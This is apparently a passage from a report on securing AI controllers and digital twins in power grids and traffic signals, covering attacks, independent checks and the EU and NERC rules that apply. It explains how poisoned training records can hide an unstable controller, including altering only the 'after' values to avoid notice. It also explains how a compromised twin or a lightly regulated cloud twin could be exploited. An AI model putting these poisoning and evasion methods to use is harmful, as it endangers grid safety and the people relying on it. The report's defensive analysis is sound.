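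The attacker alters the recorded states so that $a$ appears to be −1.5. The designer chooses $K = 1.5$, which seems to bring the system to its target in a single step. The real system's multiplier is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so an initial error of 0.01 grows to more than 10 in ten steps. Any $K$ that appears stable lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which puts the real multiplier between 1 and 3, so the error grows whichever of these values the designer chooses.

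The proof extends this to linear systems with many variables. If the attacker shifts the apparent behaviour by 2 or more, as in this example, every controller that looks stable on the falsified records will be unstable on the real system. With a smaller shift, some of these controllers would still work. The attacker needs the stored records but doesn't have to know the true system or the design method.

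However, a shift of 2 is large. Without control, the falsified system in the example would swing from side to side, growing by half at each step to about 440 times its starting size after 15 steps. If the real system normally settles by itself, anyone who plotted the falsified record would notice the growth. Digge and colleagues found similar growth when they simulated a chemical reactor. If the records are separate before-and-after pairs, the attacker can avoid this growth by altering only the "after" values.

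A twin might not catch the bad controller. If engineers fitted the twin to the same poisoned records, it would also have $a = -1.5$, and the controller would appear to work perfectly in tests on it. The shared-feed problem therefore applies to stored data as well as live readings. A twin built from equipment specifications or older, protected records would have a better chance of exposing the fault.

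### Oak Ridge's guard and the "evil" twin

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) argue that a twin running alongside the real grid could reveal attacks nobody has seen before. ORNL's article *Seeing double* describes a demonstration in which the researchers falsified the values an operator would see. Each value was valid on its own, but the twin identified them as abnormal because they did not fit the rest of the system. The article gives no detection or false alarm rates.

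Mark Buckner, one of the researchers, compares this to a film in which intruders feed a security camera a loop of an empty hallway. An infrared sensor would still pick up their body heat.

In *The Perils of Leveraging Evil Digital Twins as Security-Enhancing Enablers*, Suhail, Iqbal and Jurdak (2024) warn that a compromised twin can help an attacker. An intruder could use it to study how the real system behaves, or change its settings and delay its updates until it no longer matches that system. A more accurate twin is more useful to the defender, but an intruder can also learn more from it. They base these warnings on reasoning about possible attacks, not on an experiment. Their remedies include validating the twin's inputs and results, keeping earlier versions to restore, and designing the twin to move a system under attack into a safe state.

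Both arguments can be right because they assume different attackers. In the Oak Ridge demonstration, the false values did not corrupt the twin's own model. Buckner's infrared sensor helps only if the intruders haven't tampered with it too. If the camera and the sensor sent their signals through the same hacked computer, the guard could lose both.

Buckner expects the twin to begin by recommending actions, and later to use AI to quarantine abnormal parts of the network automatically. An attacker who could make a healthy substation look abnormal might then get the twin to disconnect it. False alarms would also matter much more than they do when the twin only displays them.

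### What an independent check would need

An independent check needs some readings that don't pass through equipment the attacker may control. In Lin and colleagues' design, the control centre tests each command using the readings it already has, because waiting for others would cause delay. Meanwhile, monitors in the substations take readings directly from the sensors and send them over a protected connection to be compared with the control centre's. If the two sets differ, somebody altered the data on the way.

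The same monitors observe the command that reaches the breaker. Otherwise, an intruder could wait for the twin to approve a harmless command and then change it.

This design still relies on the sensors and the checking software being sound. Lin and colleagues consider this reliance reasonable because tampering with many sensors at several substations is difficult. An operator who can't protect every sensor could start with those on the lines that an agent's actions are most likely to overload.

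The twin's model should also come from a different source than the agent's, so that the two don't share an error.

Finally, the operator has to decide what happens when the sources conflict. BALLAST can block an address change with little disruption, because the plant keeps running with the old addresses. A grid with an overloaded line may need action within minutes, and blocking every proposal could make things worse. In Ohio in 2003, the blackout spread partly because nobody disconnected customers in time. A grid's check therefore needs a fallback that works without the conflicting data, such as a protective relay that responds to its own measurements.

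### From water plants to grids

The 78.5 and 12.1 per cent results can't be applied to a grid because they come from an emulated plant with three safety limits, and the twin approved network changes rather than physical commands. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues state that power grids need their own physics models.

A learned twin of a grid can also be checked against a physical law, since power has to balance at each bus much as water does in a tank. But BALLAST can estimate a tank's flows from the commands to its valve and pump, whereas a grid operator can't work out from commands how much electricity customers are using. A balance check on a grid therefore needs protected meters or a reliable record of normal demand.

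Grids also leave less time for detection. A tank takes minutes to overflow, so an alarm after half a minute may be early enough. An overloaded line can also take minutes to trip, as one did in Ohio. But power shifts to other lines almost as soon as a breaker opens, so a detector that needs 20 or 30 readings would report a bad switching command only after it had taken effect.

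## What the rules require of AI and twins in grids and traffic

An operator can put an independent check between an AI controller and the equipment, but the law in Europe and the United States only sometimes requires this kind of check. Whether it does depends mostly on what the software is for and how quickly its mistakes would affect the equipment.

Three systems show the differences. The first is a voltage agent like the Jiangsu prototype, except that it sends its settings to generators in a closed loop. The second is an assistant like eGridGPT, which can recommend a change in generation but can't make it. The third is a program that sets green times at real intersections, as software did in Chattanooga.

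| Rule | Voltage agent | Operator's assistant | Traffic-signal optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably | Unclear | Yes, if a designated "critical entity" uses it |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Yes, if an attack on voltage control could seriously disrupt cross-border flows | Only if operators can't do without it | No |
| NERC standards | Yes, on the transmission grid | Unclear | No |
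| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The lawmakers' reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, is that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

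In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component, because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

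Whether the voltage agent qualifies depends on that last clause. It probably does, even if its provider sells it purely as a way to cut losses, because it could push voltage high enough to damage insulation or low enough to start a collapse.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which date from May, before the amendments became law, leave more doubt about what counts as a safety component. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and tools that only improve performance or cost do not qualify. The Commission's examples, collected in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, include no software that sets voltages or dispatches generators.

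The classification is clearer for traffic signals. In the examples, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, and the listed harms include gridlock and blocked ambulances as well as collisions. A platform that analyses the same traffic without changing the lights is not high-risk. Under that test, a twin like Chattanooga's would become high-risk once the signals began using its timings.

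McCann FitzGerald explains that the AI counts as high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a designated "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work, which may include many city councils. The same optimiser could therefore be high-risk when a national road authority uses it but not when a city council does.

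The examples conflict on how to classify the operator's assistant. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that a human operator can check them. An assistant that predicts energy consumption is not high-risk either. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. An assistant that proposes redispatch during an emergency seems closer to the high-risk example.

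The Commission also excludes tools that warn a control centre of a coming outage. It reasons that such a tool is one precaution among several, and that a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missing ones. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators dismissed a true report from a neighbouring utility because their own system had shown no alarm.

The guidelines are not binding, but the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) says national enforcement bodies will use them as a starting point. It also reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

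### What a high-risk system has to do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and ensure that it keeps logs. Training and test data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must declare how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no minimum.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. They don't have to approve each action, so the Act permits closed-loop control.

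Article 15's cybersecurity duty covers many of the attacks researchers have tried on energy agents. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Under the 2026 amendments, a system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the new route should save paperwork without lowering the standard.

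The data rule in Article 10 fits a digital twin less well. It covers data sets, including their origin and gaps, but a reinforcement-learning agent produces most of its own training data on a simulated grid. A provider could start from accurate snapshots of the grid and still train the agent on a simulator that has the wrong reactance for a power line. Article 10 doesn't mention simulators or expressly require anyone to compare the twin with the real grid, though a strict regulator might treat the simulated results as training data and the twin as their origin.

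For high-risk systems developed without training, the data rules apply only to the test data. An optimiser that learns from no data, like the one that controlled Shallowford Road in 2021, therefore has fewer data requirements to meet. The rules apply only if such a program counts as AI, which isn't certain, although the amended Act's categories for assessment bodies include AI "based on search and optimisation".

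### Older systems and retrained ones

The high-risk duties for grids and traffic were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were running late. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

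If a city council and a privately owned grid company both switch on AI control in November 2027, the council has two years and nine months to comply with the rules, but the company may never have to.

Retraining makes it unclear when the exemption would end. An agent that retrains twice a week, as the Jiangsu design did, will retrain more than 300 times in three years, and its policy may no longer resemble the one its owner installed. The Act's preamble equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the provider planned and documented at the system's first assessment. But an exempt system never had a first assessment under the Act, so it is hard to tell which retraining was planned.

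### Europe's electricity cybersecurity code

The AI Act classifies software by its purpose, while the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), the cybersecurity code for electricity, classifies business processes by how badly a cyberattack on them would disrupt power flows between countries. A process above one threshold is "high-impact", and one above a higher threshold is "critical-impact". Companies identified under the code must draw a perimeter around all the assets each process needs, and apply minimum security controls to high-impact perimeters and advanced controls to critical-impact ones.

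If voltage control on a transmission grid is above a threshold, the agent that performs it belongs inside the perimeter. The assistant probably doesn't, as long as operators can work without it. That could change without anyone deciding it should, for example if a control room cut staff because the assistant was useful and the remaining operators could no longer work without it.

It would also be hard to argue that a twin is necessary if it is used only once to train an agent, since the agent can run without it afterwards. The argument is stronger if the agent retrains on the twin every few days.

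The code deals with cloud suppliers more directly. A company that hosts a twin counts as a "critical ICT service provider" if a high-impact process needs its service and an intruder could use that service to cause an attack above the threshold. The code can also apply to suppliers outside the EU, but national authorities must identify them first. The code entered into force in June 2024, according to the Austrian grid operator APG's *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*. According to the code's preamble, the whole process is expected to take years.

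The code allows risk assessments to cover only cyberattacks, so they need not cover an accidental error in a twin, such as the wrong line status that stopped MISO's estimator in 2003.

### NERC's 15-minute test

In North America, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies on the bulk electric system (BES), broadly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above. Their central term is the BES Cyber Asset, which NERC's glossary defines as a device whose loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes of the device being needed or going wrong, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. Having backup equipment doesn't exempt a device from this definition.

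The companies group these devices into systems and rank them as high, medium or low impact, mainly by the importance of the control centre, power plant or substation they serve. Most of the requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems. According to CIP-002, the standard that sets the ranking, the time limit is meant to give "real-time" a definite meaning. The limit keeps long-range planning software out of the rules.

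A closed-loop voltage agent on the transmission grid easily meets the test, because a bad set point changes voltages within seconds. An agent on a lower-voltage neighbourhood network or a traffic-signal optimiser would usually fall outside the standards.

The assistant is harder to classify. If operators normally act on its advice within ten minutes, corrupted advice could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The guidance published with CIP-002 lists operators' awareness of the grid's condition among the services that covered systems support. This weakens the defence a utility might offer, that the operator caused the harm by deciding to act.

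A twin used only for training almost certainly fails the test. If an attacker alters its stored records on Monday and the agent retrains on them on Thursday, the first bad command comes about 4,300 minutes after the tampering, nearly 300 times the limit. A stricter reading would count from when the agent first acts on what it learned, but by then the malfunctioning device is the agent's computer. NERC's rules would protect that computer but not the twin used to train the agent.

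However, a twin connected inside a control centre's protected network gets many of the same protections because of where it is, regardless of what it does.

### Grid data and twins in the cloud

The CIP standards also protect some information. In *Grid Transformation*, Mejia identifies the two standards that matter when a utility stores this information in the cloud. CIP-011 requires the utility to identify and protect it, and CIP-004 requires the utility to control who can see it.

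The category covers information that could help someone attack the control computers, such as the layout of a control centre's network. It doesn't clearly cover a list of power lines and their reactances, which an attacker needs to calculate false readings that pass the residual test. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, has a separate category for engineering details that could help someone plan an attack on the grid. However, FERC's rules mainly cover information that companies submit to the government, not every copy on a utility's own servers.

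No CIP requirement forbids utilities from running high- and medium-impact control systems in the cloud, but they can't do it in practice, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. The standards require evidence about particular devices, while a cloud company moves its customers' work among many shared machines. Energy Central argues that this barrier makes some utilities less secure because they have fewer security services to choose from.

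A training twin that fails the 15-minute test doesn't face this obstacle. A utility could therefore keep the agent on its own heavily protected computers but train it on a cloud twin subject to much lighter rules, and an attacker would then prefer to target the twin.

NERC is trying to make cloud use workable. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that would run alongside the existing ones and better suit cloud and third-party systems. Buchanan's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) reports that NERC has raised its cloud project to high priority and is accepting informal comments until 21 August 2026.

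### NERC and FERC in 2025 and 2026

The FERC cybersecurity orders listed in MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026) concern virtual machines, basic security for low-impact systems, and monitoring inside protected networks. None is specifically about AI, but the monitoring rule might help reveal an intruder who was changing an AI agent's readings inside the control centre.

Another new standard, CIP-012-2, took effect on 1 July 2026. It protects real-time monitoring data sent between control centres, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. It should stop anyone from altering readings in transit between them, but it can't correct readings that were falsified at the substation.

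NERC considered AI directly in its January 2026 roadmap, which compared the CIP standards with emerging risks. In a survey for the roadmap, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks. Supply chains ranked first, cloud systems eighth and stolen grid information 19th. The recommendations Buchanan lists include stronger logins, encryption and the cloud project, but none is specific to AI.

The ranking is a plausible reason for NERC to start elsewhere, especially with no confirmed attack on a grid's AI controller. But it is weak evidence about the lower-ranked risks, because the survey drew only 88 responses and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president for engineering and standards, acknowledges a wider problem in remarks published by the American Public Power Association, describing the operating environment as "evolving faster than the scope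 and cadence of standards development".

CIP-010 requires utilities to control changes to a recorded baseline, which includes the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update an AI model and change how a tool behaves without touching that baseline. For example, if an assistant sends its questions to a model on the vendor's servers, an update to that model could change the assistant's advice about an overloaded line overnight. The program in the control room would stay the same, so the utility's change process would record nothing.

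### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is non-binding guidance published in December 2025 by CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, so the guidance is relevant to all three systems, including traffic signals in American cities.

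Under the agencies' four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, use AI only where there is a good reason to, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies warn that models can become less accurate as conditions change and that staff may lose skills they no longer practise. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

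For the voltage agent, following this advice would mean giving operators a tested way to return to conventional automatic control. A city could use actuated signals as the same kind of fallback. The assistant's users would need enough practice without it to notice when its advice was wrong. The agencies also want operators to find out from vendors where a product contains AI and to keep the ability to switch it off. A utility could also use its vendor contract to require notice of model updates, which CIP-010 might miss.

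The guidance also favours sending data out of the control network to an AI system rather than giving that system a standing connection into the network. This is sensible because an intruder who took over the twin would then have no direct path to a breaker. But a US utility that followed the advice would be moving its twin outside the protected network, where NERC's rules might no longer apply to it. If they didn't, protecting the twin's records from poisoning would be up to the utility.
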